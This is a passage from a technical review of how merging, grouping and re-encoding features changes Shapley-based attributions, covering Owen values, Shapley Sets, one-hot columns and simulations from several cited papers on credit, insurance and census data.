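Changing α hardly affects any prediction on real data, but it changes the marginal Shapley values of the first two features, which are (1 + α)X₁ and (1 − α)X₂. At α = 0 the two features get almost equal credit, and at α = 1 the first gets all of it. The conditional Shapley values stay close to X₁ and X₂ as α changes.

If we group the first two features, their total is close to 2X₁ in both versions and for every α. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that whenever the groups are statistically independent of one another, the marginal and conditional versions give identical group Shapley values, and these values are stable. The game between groups leaves out only whole groups, and the known groups carry no information about the missing ones, so the average is the same whether or not it takes the known features into account.

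By the sum property, the totals of the Owen values are stable too. Summed Shapley values aren't guaranteed to be stable. In the earlier example f = X₂X₃, the two versions give different sums even though the groups are independent. The Owen values of individual members aren't guaranteed to be stable either, because dividing a group's total still requires coalitions that contain only part of the group.

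To test this numerically, they generated 25,000 cases in which X₁ and X₂ both depend closely on one hidden quantity, X₃ is independent, and the output is 3X₂X₃ plus a little noise. They trained two boosted-tree models on these data, one with XGBoost and one with a standard gradient-boosting method. The models' predictions differed by only 0.09, compared with a typical output of 1.37. Yet their marginal Shapley values differed by 0.181 for X₁ and 0.186 for X₂, because the XGBoost model ignored X₁ and the other relied heavily on it. When X₁ and X₂ were placed in one group, the group's value differed by 0.052 between the models.

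In a second test, they trained five XGBoost models on data with different amounts of noise and compared each with the true function. All five were accurate to within about 5%. But the attributions of X₁ were off by 0.674 for the model trained without noise in X₁ and X₂, and by 0.067 for the model trained with the most noise. The attributions of the group were off by only 0.027 to 0.044.

The third test used real data on credit card defaults, with twenty features, and the two-step Shapley value, which is related to the Owen value but takes less computation. It also sums to the group Shapley value. Each member gets its Shapley value with all other groups absent, plus an equal share of whatever remains of the group's total. A member that the model ignores can therefore get a share of what its group contributes jointly with other groups. For the model x₁x₃, with x₁ and x₂ in one group, the two-step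 value gives x₁ and x₂ 1/4 each, while the Owen value gives them 1/2 and 0.

With twelve groups, six monthly bill amounts formed one group. Each bill amount ranked below the customer's credit limit, but the group ranked above it. The paper also compared two models at four levels of grouping, from fifteen groups down to six. The group attributions differed less between the models than the individual ones. This effect was weaker than in the artificial data, which the paper attributes to weaker dependence and to the similarity of the two models.

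These results are good evidence that grouping removes arbitrary differences between similar models. But sometimes those differences matter. If X₁ were a protected feature, an auditor would want to know that one model uses it and the other doesn't, and the group's value doesn't show this.

### Groups that do not interact

Unlike the Owen value, *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) finds the groups itself, choosing them so that no interaction crosses from one to another. It tries to write the game as a sum of parts that share no features, and gives each group the worth of its part.

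For f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with all features at 1 and a baseline of zeros, each feature has a Shapley value of 1. Shapley Sets groups x₂ with x₃ and attributes 1 to x₁ and 2 to the pair. Sivill and Flach consider this more faithful to the model, since setting either x₂ or x₃ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting x₁ to zero lowers it by 1.

If no interaction crosses groups, two groups can merge without changing their total or any other group's value, because every dividend that could cause a difference is zero in the game between groups. Each group adds its stand-alone worth to every set of other groups, so it is a dummy player, and any rule that satisfies the dummy axiom gives it that worth. Each group's Shapley value therefore equals its Banzhaf value, and both efficiency and 2-efficiency hold. This does not contradict the impossibility results, which concern rules that have to work for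 all games.

To find the groups, the algorithm draws inputs from the data and tests whether the worth of two sets of features together differs from the sum of their separate worths. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the algorithm splits one of the sets in half and repeats the test until it finds the individual features responsible. The running time grows as n log n.

The same procedure works with the conditional game, where copies of a feature also interact. Suppose the model is f = x₁ + x₃ and X₂ is an exact copy of X₃. Conditional Shapley values divide the credit for x₃ between the two copies, so adding the copy halves the value of x₃. Shapley Sets gives the pair the value x₃ had alone. In a simulation by Sivill and Flach, adding an unused copy of one feature raised the average error of conditional Shapley values from 0.073 to 0.150, but raised that of Shapley Sets only from 0.071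 to 0.074.

Sivill and Flach's other comparisons are less informative. On three artificial functions with seven features, Shapley Sets had no error, while Shapley values had average errors between 0.335 and 1.143. But they defined each feature's correct score as the value of its whole group, which Shapley values can't match because they divide that value among the group's members. On real data, they deleted the top-ranked feature or set and checked how close the prediction came to the baseline. On the Boston housing data, the remaining distance was 0.007 with conditional Shapley Sets and 0.046 with a common approximation of Shapley values. But they acknowledge that a set can contain several features, so deleting it may remove more of the input.

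The greatest limitation is that many models don't separate into parts. For x₁x₂x₃, the method returns a single group with the whole output, which Sivill and Flach concede is not a useful explanation. The same happens with x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄, because a chain of pairs connects all four features. Groups that don't interact with each other therefore exist mainly where merging was already harmless. The result also depends on the threshold, and Sivill and Flach found that the groups varied widely under the usual setting when they used the conditional game.

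### Choosing and reporting the groups

The third common approach is to group features by meaning. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) study models that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer stage from the activity of many genes. They group the genes by biological pathway, using a public database. One gene can belong to several pathways, so the groups overlap and the group Shapley value and the Owen value don't apply. Instead, they add up the attributions of each pathway's genes and correct for double counting. These adjusted sums lack the protection against merging that a game between groups provides.

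The three approaches can give very different results for the same model. In the loan example, suppose the model requires a sufficient income and a valid name, number and expiry date on the document. Suppose also that names and numbers in the data tend to be valid or invalid together, while the validity of the expiry date is unrelated to either.

| Group by | Groups | Document, total | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
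| Meaning | document columns; income | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Dependence | name and number; expiry; income | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Interaction | all four together | no separate value | no separate value |

Groups based on meaning are the easiest to understand, and they stay the same when someone retrains the model or collects new data. Groups based on dependence make the choice between the marginal and conditional games matter less, but they depend on the dataset and a cut-off. In the credit card data, raising the cut-off from 0.46 to 0.77 reduced the number of groups from fifteen to six. Groups based on interaction solve the merging problem between groups, but they change with the model and may leave nothing to compare. For an explanation to a loan applicant, grouping by meaning seems the best starting point, with dependence as a check on whether the groups are reasonably separate.

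One objection is that these methods only replace an arbitrary choice of features with an arbitrary choice of groups. The choice of groups can change the result greatly. Suppose a model outputs 1 if ten conditions all hold and 0 otherwise. The Owen value of a condition is 1/2 if it stands alone and the other nine form one group, but 1/30 if it belongs to a group of five and the other five stand alone. Someone could therefore choose the groups to make a feature look unimportant.

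But ordinary Shapley values involve the same choice. They are the Owen values when every column is its own group, and that grouping usually comes from how the data were stored, without anyone having decided that it is right. Declaring the groups lets readers see and question the choice.

In the second item of their proposed checklist for attribution studies, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state what counts as a feature, such as a pixel, a token, a category split into yes-or-no columns or a structured group. They warn that attributions at different levels are not directly comparable unless the study states how the levels correspond. For the same reason, they recommend checking that two methods use the same features before concluding that the methods disagree.

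This item doesn't require a reason for the grouping or results under a second one. Both would help against deliberate manipulation, as would fixing the groups before computing any attributions. A reader who disagrees with the published groups can't convert the values to a different grouping, because that requires the worths of other coalitions. The reader would need either access to the model or a second set of results.

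## Constructed models: the same information recorded in two ways

Attributions can change even if nobody merges or splits a feature, as with the two ways of counting late payments. This can happen when a new column combines several old ones. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves that recoding each column separately, such as replacing income in dollars with income in euros or with its logarithm, changes no Shapley value.

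### Late payments counted in two ways

Besides the numbers of short and long delays (x₁ and x₂, under and over three months), the credit model of Chen and colleagues includes yearly income (x₃). Its output is

f = σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. (Income raises the predicted risk here, which is odd, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.) If the lender records the total number of late payments t instead of x₁, the same output comes from σ(−10 + t + x₂ + x₃).

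Suppose an applicant has no short delays, 40 long ones and an income of 20, and the baseline is all zeros. In the original coding, the long delays alone raise the score from −10 to 70, and income alone raises it to 10. Either is enough to bring the output close to 1. The number of short delays equals its baseline value, so it adds nothing. Long delays and income therefore get 1/2 each, and the late-payment columns together get 1/2.

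In the new coding the applicant becomes (40, 40, 20). Chen and colleagues print (20, 20, 20), but their conversion matrix gives 40 for both late-payment columns. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, because any single column is enough to bring the output close to 1 with either set of numbers. This is the "at least one" model from earlier, so each column gets 1/3 and the late-payment columns now total 2/3.

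| | Short and long delays | Total and long delays |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, summed Shapley value | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Late payments, group Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Late payments, summed Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income, Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Income, Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The group Shapley value stays the same because it uses only inputs in which the late-payment columns are all at their actual values or all at the baseline. Such an input describes the same person in both codings, so the output is the same. This observation is the whole proof by Chen and colleagues, and it applies to every reversible recoding inside a group. The summed value also uses coalitions that contain only one late-payment column, and recoding changes their worth.

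By 2-efficiency, the Banzhaf values of two columns always add up to the value of the merged column, so reversible recoding can't change their sum, but it can change the sum for three columns. Suppose a lender counts delays of over 30, over 60 and over 90 days in three columns, and all of an applicant's delays lasted longer than 90 days. Any one of the three columns or income is enough for an output of 1. The Banzhaf values of the three columns then add up to 3/8, as with the three redundant document columns. If the lender counts each delay in only one column, they add up to 1/2.

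Forty long delays are far more than a real applicant would have, and they make the effect large. For an applicant with three long delays and an income of 6, the output is 0.88 and the late-payment totals are 0.44 and 0.50. If the model added up its terms without σ, features wouldn't interact and both codings would give the same total. Constructed models like this one prove that the effect exists and show where it comes from, but not how often it matters, because their authors choose both the model and the input.

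### Ratios

Financial analysts often replace an amount with a ratio. Chen and colleagues consider a bankruptcy model with total assets (x₁), retained earnings (x₂) and sales (x₃),

f = σ(−10 + 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 5x₃),

for a company where all three equal 5. If the table contains the ratio r = x₂/x₁ instead of retained earnings, the model becomes σ(−10 + 3x₁ + 4x₁r + 5x₃), and r equals 1.

Assets and earnings have a summed Shapley value of 0.66 in the original coding, because each of the three features brings the output close to 1 by itself. With the ratio, the sum is 0.50, because the ratio has no effect while assets are at their baseline of zero and so can't bring the output close to 1 by itself. The group Shapley value is about 0.50 in both codings.

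The example doesn't define the ratio at a baseline of zeros, where it is zero divided by zero. Setting it to zero reproduces the figure of 0.50, and any positive number would give nearly the same result here. In a less extreme model, the choice could change the summed value. It can't change the group value, because the rewritten model ignores the ratio when assets are zero.

Chen and colleagues also test integrated gradients, another attribution method. It moves all features together along a straight line from the baseline to the input and divides the change in output among them according to the slope in each direction. If a recoding uses only sums and differences, the line stays straight and a group's total doesn't change. The late-payment columns, for example, get 4/5 in both codings. Recoding with a ratio bends the line. Halfway along it, assets and the ratio are both at half their final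 values, so retained earnings are at only a quarter of theirs. The total for assets and retained earnings changes from 0.58 to 0.49.

### A worse record and a lower total

One would expect the attribution to late payments to rise, or at least not to fall, when an applicant's payment record gets worse. Chen and colleagues check this with the model

f = σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃),

where x₁ is the number of late payments, x₂ the amount overdue and x₃ an external credit score. With all three at 2 and a baseline of zeros, x₁ and x₂ have a summed Shapley value of 1.33. If the number of late payments rises to 4, the sum falls to 1.16, which Chen and colleagues call absurd.

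The fall comes from a single coalition, in which only the late payments and the credit score have their actual values. In this coalition, two late payments don't outweigh the credit score and the output stays near 0, but four do and the output is near 1. The Shapley formula gives a sixth of this increase to the credit score, whose value rises from −1/3 to −1/6. Because the full output was already close to 1, the other two features together have to lose what the credit score gains. The group value stays near 1 because it doesn't use this coalition, and the summed Banzhaf value also stays near 1.

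The lower sum reflects a real drop in the credit score's influence. But a lender who reports only the total for late payments would tell the applicant with the worse record that late payments mattered less.

Longer delays can have the same effect. In the model σ(−10 + 5x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), x₁ and x₂ are again the numbers of short and long delays. Turning three short delays into long ones changes the input from (3, 3, 2) to (0, 6, 2) and lowers the summed Shapley value of the delays from 1.25 to 1.00. The group value again stays near 1.

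These examples correspond to four requirements that Chen and colleagues propose for a group's total:

| Requirement | Summed Shapley value | Summed integrated gradients | Group Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding the group with sums and differences doesn't change the total | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recoding the group with ratios doesn't change the total | No | No | Yes |
| The total doesn't fall when a risk factor in the group rises | No | No | Yes |
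| The total doesn't fall when a more serious risk factor replaces a lesser one | No | No | Yes |

The group value meets the last two requirements because a worse record can raise but not lower the worth of coalitions that contain the whole group, and does not change the worth of the others. This depends on choosing the right groups. A debt-to-income ratio combines two columns, so a lender who wants protection from that recoding has to put both in one group. Chen and colleagues recommend grouping features that describe the same thing in the same unit when there is no single natural way to record them.

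### One applicant in real data

Chen and colleagues illustrate their argument with Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers with ten features. Three of these count payments that were 30 to 59 days, 60 to 89 days, and 90 or more days late. One could record the same history by counting payments at least 30, at least 60 and at least 90 days late. The formula Chen and colleagues print for this recoding is wrong. Its middle column adds the two shorter categories, so the last column is the sum of the other two, and nobody could recover the original counts. Adding the two longer categories instead makes the recoding reversible.

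They then trained a neural network whose predicted risk must rise with each additional or longer payment delay. They explained its prediction for a 30-year-old whose card balances slightly exceeded the credit limit and who had been 30 to 59 days late five times, 60 to 89 days late twice and at least 90 days late twice. The ratio of balances to credit limit had the highest individual attribution under the Shapley value, the Owen value and integrated gradients. Among feature groups, late payments had the highest attribution under all three methods, and their attribution was much higher under the Owen value than under the other two.

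Next, they changed one of the 30-to-59-day delays to a 60-to-89-day delay. The late-payment total fell under the summed Shapley value and integrated gradients, but not under the Owen value, whose group totals equal the group Shapley values.

So the problem can occur in a trained model with ordinary accuracy, but one applicant isn't enough to show how common it is. The all-zero baseline is also artificial, since it includes an age of zero. The paper's appendix caps all late-payment counts at four, but this applicant has five short delays. If the cap applied, the altered applicant had an extra late payment instead of a longer one, which makes a lower total even harder to defend.

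### Categories as columns

One-hot coding, which turns a category into several yes-or-no columns, is also reversible, but it changes the number of players. In the census data that Parv Patel (2026) uses in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, 12 features become 106 columns, 15 of them for occupation. Even a yes-or-no feature can become two columns, such as "smoker=yes" and "smoker=no" in an example from Hwang and colleagues. Each column determines the other, and they note that explanations that include both can be redundant or counterintuitive.

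Exactly one of a categorical feature's columns should be 1, but some coalitions break this rule. Suppose a housing feature has three values: owner, renter and living with family. A model outputs 1 for owners with high incomes and 0 for everyone else. The applicant is an owner with a high income, and the baseline is a renter with a low income. If housing is one feature, housing and income each have a Shapley value of 1/2.

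The model now has three housing columns. The family column is 0 in both the input and the baseline, so it has no effect. A coalition that contains the owner column but not the renter column gives the model an applicant in two categories, while one that contains the renter column but not the owner column gives it an applicant in none. Real data contain no such applicants, so models that agree on every real applicant can still give different outputs for these.

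| Impossible applicants that the model treats as owners | Owner column | Renter column | Housing, summed | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in two categories | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Those in no category | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Neither kind | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Both kinds | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

These four models give the same output for every real applicant, yet housing's summed Shapley value ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. Its group Shapley value is 1/2 in every row, because the columns together always describe either an owner or a renter. The columns' Banzhaf values also sum to 1/2, as do their Owen values, although the impossible applicants affect how the Owen value divides that 1/2 between the columns.

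*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns about the same problem and solves it by making the encoding step part of the model. The explainer then works with the original housing feature, and all the housing columns change together. This gives the group Shapley value with each categorical feature's columns as a group. Parv Patel also keeps the encoding inside the model. He points out that a baseline made by averaging the numerical codes for occupations can contain a fraction that matches no occupation, which the encoding turns into a row of zeros. He therefore uses 40 real people from the training data as baselines.

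### Adding up the columns

Many researchers instead compute a Shapley value for each column and add them up. Amoukou and colleagues call this practice "generally not justified and false". Their paper is mainly about tree-based models, but their result on categorical features holds for any model under the conditional version of the game. They replace a categorical feature with K possible values by K − 1 columns, where a row of zeros stands for the remaining value. If the columns count as one player, that player's Shapley value equals that of the original feature, and the other feature's Shapley value is also unchanged.

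Impossible inputs do not affect this result. Amoukou and colleagues set the model's output to 0 for these inputs, but conditional Shapley values average only over cases that can occur, so any other number would give the same result. Adding up the columns' Shapley values still gives the wrong answer because the number of players has changed.

In the housing example, suppose the three housing values are equally common and half the applicants in each housing group have high incomes. The average output is then 1/6, which leaves 5/6 to explain for an owner with a high income.

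| How the table records housing | Housing, summed Shapley value |
|---|---|
| One feature | 0.50 |
| All three columns | 0.46 |
| Renter and family columns | 0.53 |
| Owner column and one of the others | 0.49 |

All four tables contain the same information. The differences are small here, and treating the columns as one player gives 0.50 every time.

A similar result holds for the marginal version. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) prove that the Shapley value of the original category equals the sum of its columns' Owen values when each category's columns form a group. They call adding up the columns' ordinary Shapley values a common misconception. In *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, Laberge and Pequignot (2022) adapt a fast Shapley algorithm for tree-based models to groups of columns, and name one-hot coding as an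 important use.

The error in the sum depends on how strongly the category interacts with other features. Amoukou and colleagues constructed a model that multiplies three numbers by coefficients that depend on a category with values a, b and c. For the input they plot, the three numbers give an output of −5.03 in category a, 15.23 in b and 0.49 in c. With such strong interactions, the sign of the category's summed value depended on whether they encoded the category in three columns or two, and often differed from the sign of its true Shapley value. When they repeated the comparison on 1,000 new inputs, they found large errors for almost all of them, and the errors were much worse with two columns than with three.

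*Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas, 2020) reports smaller errors in a simulation where the model adds up one amount per feature. With three features of three categories each, they estimated conditional Shapley values in two ways, once treating each feature as a whole and once adding up the values of its columns. When the features were independent, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.0274 and 0.0278, because no interaction then connects the columns of different features and the sum is exact. With a correlation of 0.9 between the variables that generated the categories, the errors were 0.0259 for whole features and 0.0432 for the sums. Some of this gap may come from the estimation, since the method fits different statistical models to the columns. Using columns also took about eight times as long.

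Amoukou and colleagues also tried both approaches on census data, with a random forest that used only marital status, type of employer, race and education. Among 5,000 randomly drawn people, the ranking of the features changed in 10% of cases. Education looked important when they added up the Shapley values of its columns and unimportant when they treated the columns as one player. They caution that the difference could be larger or smaller on other data. All four features were categorical, so the 10% may not carry over to a model that relies mostly on numerical features.

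## Simulations: group values against summed values

Simulations can show how much the difference between group and summed Shapley values depends on the model, the groups and the correlations between features. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) provides the most direct test of this kind. It uses the conditional version of the game, which accounts for correlations between features.

### When the two values must agree

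Jullum and colleagues prove that the two values are equal under two conditions:

- The model is a sum of functions, one for each group, so features from different groups don't interact in it.
- The groups are statistically independent, so knowing the features in one group reveals nothing about those in another.

If a model is the sum of a function of location features and a function of income features, and the two groups are independent, then learning an income feature changes only the income part of the expected output. The game is therefore the sum of a game among the location features and a game among the income features, so only coalitions within a single group can have nonzero dividends. Each group's Shapley value then equals its stand-alone worth, as with the groups in Shapley Sets. Its members' individual values add up to the same amount because the Shapley value is efficient in each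 group's game.

The proof also makes individual Shapley values faster to compute, because each one depends only on coalitions within the feature's own group. With 50 features in five groups of ten, the formula for one feature has 512 terms instead of more than 500 trillion. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* adds that under the same conditions, the marginal and conditional versions give the same summed values.

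The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An interaction between two features from different groups breaks the first condition, but both rules divide it equally between the groups. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, derive the same result for a Shapley value that divides a model's predictive performance instead of a single prediction. Two-way interactions between groups cancel out of the difference between a group's value and the sum of its features' values, leaving only higher-order interactions. The paper suggests using this difference to measure how strong those interactions are, but the difference can be zero even when they are present. For example, if the model is x₁x₂x₃x₄ and the groups are {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, each group gets half under both rules.

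### How correlation creates interactions

A linear model has no interactions, but the conditional game built from it can have them. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, work this out for two correlated Gaussian features. Knowing x₁ already reveals something about x₂, so learning x₂ as well adds less than learning x₂ alone would. The pair's dividend corrects for this overlap.

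The group and summed values can differ only when there are at least three features. Consider x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where each feature has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 1/2 with each of the others. All three features equal 1 for the input. If we know one feature, we expect each of the others to be 1/2, so a single feature is worth 2. If we know two, we expect the third to be 2/3, so a pair is worth 8/3. All three together are worth 3.

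The dividends are therefore 2 for each feature, −4/3 for each pair and 1 for all three. The pair dividends are negative because the two features in each pair carry some of the same information. Subtracting the overlap of every pair removes too much of what all three features share, and the three-way dividend adds the excess back.

Each feature has a Shapley value of 1, so the values of x₁ and x₂ sum to 2. The merged feature's value is the average of 8/3 and 3 − 2, which is 11/6. In the marginal version, which ignores correlation, each feature's value is its own term in the model, as *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes for a similar linear model, so merging x₁ and x₂ does not change their total.

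The table shows how much the summed value of x₁ and x₂ exceeds their merged value in this model, for different correlations within and between groups.

| Correlation of x₃ with x₁ and x₂ | x₁ and x₂ uncorrelated | x₁ and x₂ equally correlated | Correlation of 0.87 between x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.137 |
| 0.7 | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.324 |
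| 0.9 | impossible | 0.426 | 0.419 |

Correlation inside the group has no effect by itself, but it can greatly enlarge the effect of a weak correlation with the outside feature.

Fumagalli and colleagues ran a simulation with a model that uses three features and ignores a fourth. When all four had pairwise correlations of 0.9, the unused feature's stand-alone worth was about as high as that of the others, because it carried so much information about them.

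### Ten features in three or five groups

Jullum and colleagues simulated ten Gaussian features with a variance of 1 and gave every pair the same correlation of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They used two groupings, one with three groups of four, four and two features, and the other with five groups of two.

They used six models. Three start from a weighted sum of the features and three from a sum of their cosines. Within each set, one model has no interactions, one has interactions only inside groups, and one has interactions only between groups. All the interactions involve two features. In the linear set they are simple products, and in the cosine set they have the form

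h(a, b) = ab + ab² + a²b.

For 100 test inputs, Jullum and colleagues computed each group's value under both rules and averaged the absolute differences over the groups. They rescaled every model's output to a standard deviation of 1 to make the differences comparable. They used the true distribution of the features, so errors in estimating it could not affect the results.

In all three linear models, the difference between the two rules grew with the correlation. Adding products of features from different groups did not increase the difference. The dividends predict this for independent features, because each product creates only a two-way interaction. The cosine models without interactions, or with interactions only inside groups, behaved much like the linear ones.

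When all correlations are equal, one can't tell whether correlation inside groups or between them causes the difference between group values and summed values. In another experiment, Jullum and colleagues therefore fixed the correlation inside groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between them. (For groups of four, 0.87 is about the lowest value that allows a correlation of 0.9 between groups.) Weak correlation between groups produced only small differences, despite the strong correlation inside them. With three groups, every increase in the between-group correlation raised the difference, while with five groups only a strong correlation did.

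The differences were generally larger with three groups than with five. Jullum and colleagues suggest that larger groups may make the summed values more variable. Dividends suggest a more specific reason. An interaction among three features makes the two rules disagree if two of the features are in one group and the third is in another. This is true of 80 of the 120 trios with the three groups, but only 40 with the five groups of two. An interaction among all ten features doesn't make the rules disagree with the five groups, because each group has two features.

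Part of the contrast also comes from averaging over groups. If one group gains 1/6 and another loses 1/6, the average absolute difference is 1/9 with three groups and 1/15 with five. So the results don't show that splitting features into more groups always makes the choice of rule less important.

### A result that conflicts with the mathematics

For the cosine model with interactions between groups, Jullum and colleagues report a large difference between group values and summed values even when the features are independent, with no further increase as the correlation rises. They conclude that the two often disagree when the model is non-additive. But every interaction in this model is between two features, so the exact values cannot differ when the features are independent.

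One interaction is enough to check this. Let x₁ and x₅ both equal 1, so that h(x₁, x₅) is 3. If only x₁ is known, the expected value of h is 1, because x₅ has a mean of 0 and its square has a mean of 1. It is also 1 if only x₅ is known. The dividends are therefore 1 for each feature and 1 for the pair, so each feature gets 3/2. In the game between groups, the two groups that contain x₁ and x₅ have the same three worths and also get 3/2 each. By additivity, the same argument applies to the other six interactions and the cosines, for any input and both groupings.

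Sampling error is a possible cause. Jullum and colleagues estimated each coalition's worth from 1,000 random draws, which they say is why the difference is not exactly zero even when both conditions hold. The standard error of each estimate is about 3% of the standard deviation that remains in the output once the coalition's features are known. That remaining standard deviation can be unusually large when a coalition contains only one of two interacting features and its value is extreme, because h multiplies the unknown feature by both the known value and its square. Coalitions of whole groups often contain only one of the two features when the interactions are between groups, but never when they are within groups.

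This could explain why only one of the cosine models behaved differently, but the paper doesn't test it. An error in the code or in the printed formula could also be responsible. Repeating the experiment with 100 times as many draws would help identify the cause, because sampling error should shrink to about a tenth of its size, while a real difference would remain. For independent features, one could also calculate the worths exactly, as above. Until someone does either, this result is not evidence that two-way interactions between groups matter.

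### Other simulations

Average differences can hide large variation between inputs. In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) varied one numerical feature over 100 values in a model like the one from the previous section, whose coefficients depend on a category. They found that the errors from summing the Shapley values of the category's columns were very uneven across this range, and they describe these errors as difficult to anticipate in practice.

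Correlation between groups still affects group Shapley values. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of ten features, where the second was almost a copy of the first and the third was nearly unrelated to either. The group Shapley values for predictive performance were 4.12, 4.01 and 1.54. But leaving out either of the first two groups and retraining the model barely changed its error, because the other group supplied the same information. Leaving out the third raised the error by 1.01. The Shapley values split the credit between the two near-copies, as they do for two redundant columns.

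*The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) measures a group's importance over a whole dataset by adding up its features' contributions to each prediction, taking the absolute value of the sum, and averaging over all cases. In a simulation with a million cases, two features pushed the prediction in opposite directions. When the features were independent, the pair was slightly more important than either feature alone, but much less important than the sum of their separate importances. When they were highly correlated, the pair was less important than either feature alone, because their contributions nearly cancelled in most cases.

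This difference appears only because the absolute value of a sum is smaller than the sum of the absolute values when contributions have opposite signs. Merging players does not cause it. In a model that adds up one function per feature, each feature's contribution is its marginal Shapley value, and the group and summed values agree for every prediction. Researchers who rank groups by average absolute Shapley values therefore have to add the values within each group before taking absolute values, or they may mistake this effect for the one in Lehrer's theorem.

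*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), a paper on explaining predictions from time series, uses simulated data with twelve variables in four known groups and five known time segments. One or two combinations of a group and a segment determine the outcome, and the simulations test whether the method can find them. This is a useful check on a way of choosing groups, but it does not compare group values with summed values.

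### From simulated features to insurance claims

Jullum and colleagues prove when the two rules agree, but not how far apart they are when the proof's conditions fail. Their simulations measure that difference only for Gaussian features and one set of formulas. None of the models contains an interaction among three or more features, so correlation is the only source of a real difference. A model that multiplies features from several groups could produce large differences without any correlation. The average difference also doesn't show whether the ranking of the groups changed, which may be what a user cares about most.

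With real data, analysts also have to estimate the distribution of the features. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that offers many estimation methods and a score for comparing them. The score can rank the methods, but it can't measure how close even the best one comes to the true worths. An observed difference between group and summed values may therefore include estimation error as well as the effect of merging.

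Jullum and colleagues' 2021 paper also applies group Shapley values to car insurance. They trained a random forest on 10,302 records with 23 features to predict whether a customer had made a claim, and grouped the features into personal information, track record and car information. The average predicted probability was 0.273. For a 37-year-old father with a recent claim, a revoked licence and ten points on his driving record, track record significantly raised the prediction. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the prediction, while track record and, to a lesser extent, car information raised it.

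These explanations are plausible, but the example includes no summed values for comparison. The two rules could give considerably different results here because the groups are so unequal in size. The paper lists thirteen personal features and four in each of the other two groups. If an interaction involved all 21 features, personal information would get 13/21 of the interaction's dividend under the summed rule and 1/3 under the group rule.

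Checking this would take much more computation, since 23 features form more than eight million coalitions. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, a workshop version of the paper, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas say they know of no general way to calculate group values from individual ones or the reverse. They also explain a model of bowel disease that uses 4,834 genes, grouped into 23 sets. Even the group values required a sample of 5,000 coalitions, and exact summed values would be infeasible to compute.

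## Experiments on trained models: encodings, rankings and units

Few experiments on trained models compute both a group's merged value and the sum of its members' values. Patel and colleagues and Amoukou and colleagues did so on census data. More often, experiments change the data, the attribution rule or the size of the units, so merging is at most one of several causes of the result.

### Age ranges and race categories

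Hwang and colleagues tested how common ways of preparing data affect SHAP values. Their main dataset comes from US census records for Virginia in 2018. It covers 46,144 people and eight features, including age and race, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided age into varying numbers of ranges, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people. For each version of the data, they trained a new model with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and explained its predictions with SHAP.

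When age was divided into only a few ranges, its average attribution was low. With more ranges, the average rose, and age was the most important feature for a larger share of people. For some people, age's rank differed by up to 20 places from its rank in a model trained on exact ages. Where age ranked first in that model, it often dropped three to five places. When the ranges had equal width, age's rank changed the most for people in the third range.

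A feature cannot move 20 places in a list of eight, so the ranking must count each yes-or-no column of the categorical features as a separate entry. The rank of age therefore depends on how many columns the other features have. If age drops from first to fifth place, four other features may have overtaken it, or only four columns of one feature.

Hwang and colleagues started with four race categories (White, Black, Asian and other), then in each version kept one and combined the other three. The average attribution to race fell in every version. When they kept only White separate, the average fell slightly, but the share of people for whom race mattered most fell sharply. When they kept only Asian separate, both fell considerably, although race had a higher average attribution than before among the few people for whom it still ranked first. The largest reductions come from separate experiments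 with a fixed model. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, combining the White and Black categories brought the attribution to race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues warn that someone could use such choices to mislead an auditor.

These results are good evidence that explanations depend on data preparation, but they don't isolate the effect that Lehrer's axiom describes, because cutting age into ranges coarsens one feature rather than merging several. Suppose a model approves only applicants over 40, and we explain its approval of a 45-year-old with a 30-year-old as the baseline. Age gets all the credit. If the data record only "below 50" and "50 or over", the applicant and the baseline have the same value, so age gets zero in any model trained on those data. The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree in both cases.

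Retraining is a second cause, because a model that can no longer see exact ages may rely more on features that correlate with age.

Merging may also affect the results of the race experiments. The attribution to race is a sum over its columns, and combining four categories into two leaves fewer columns, which could change the total by itself. One could separate the causes by calculating the attribution to race twice for each trained model, once as a sum over columns and once with all the race columns as a single player. The difference between the two values for the same model would be the effect of merging, while any change in the single player's value between models would come from coarsening and retraining.

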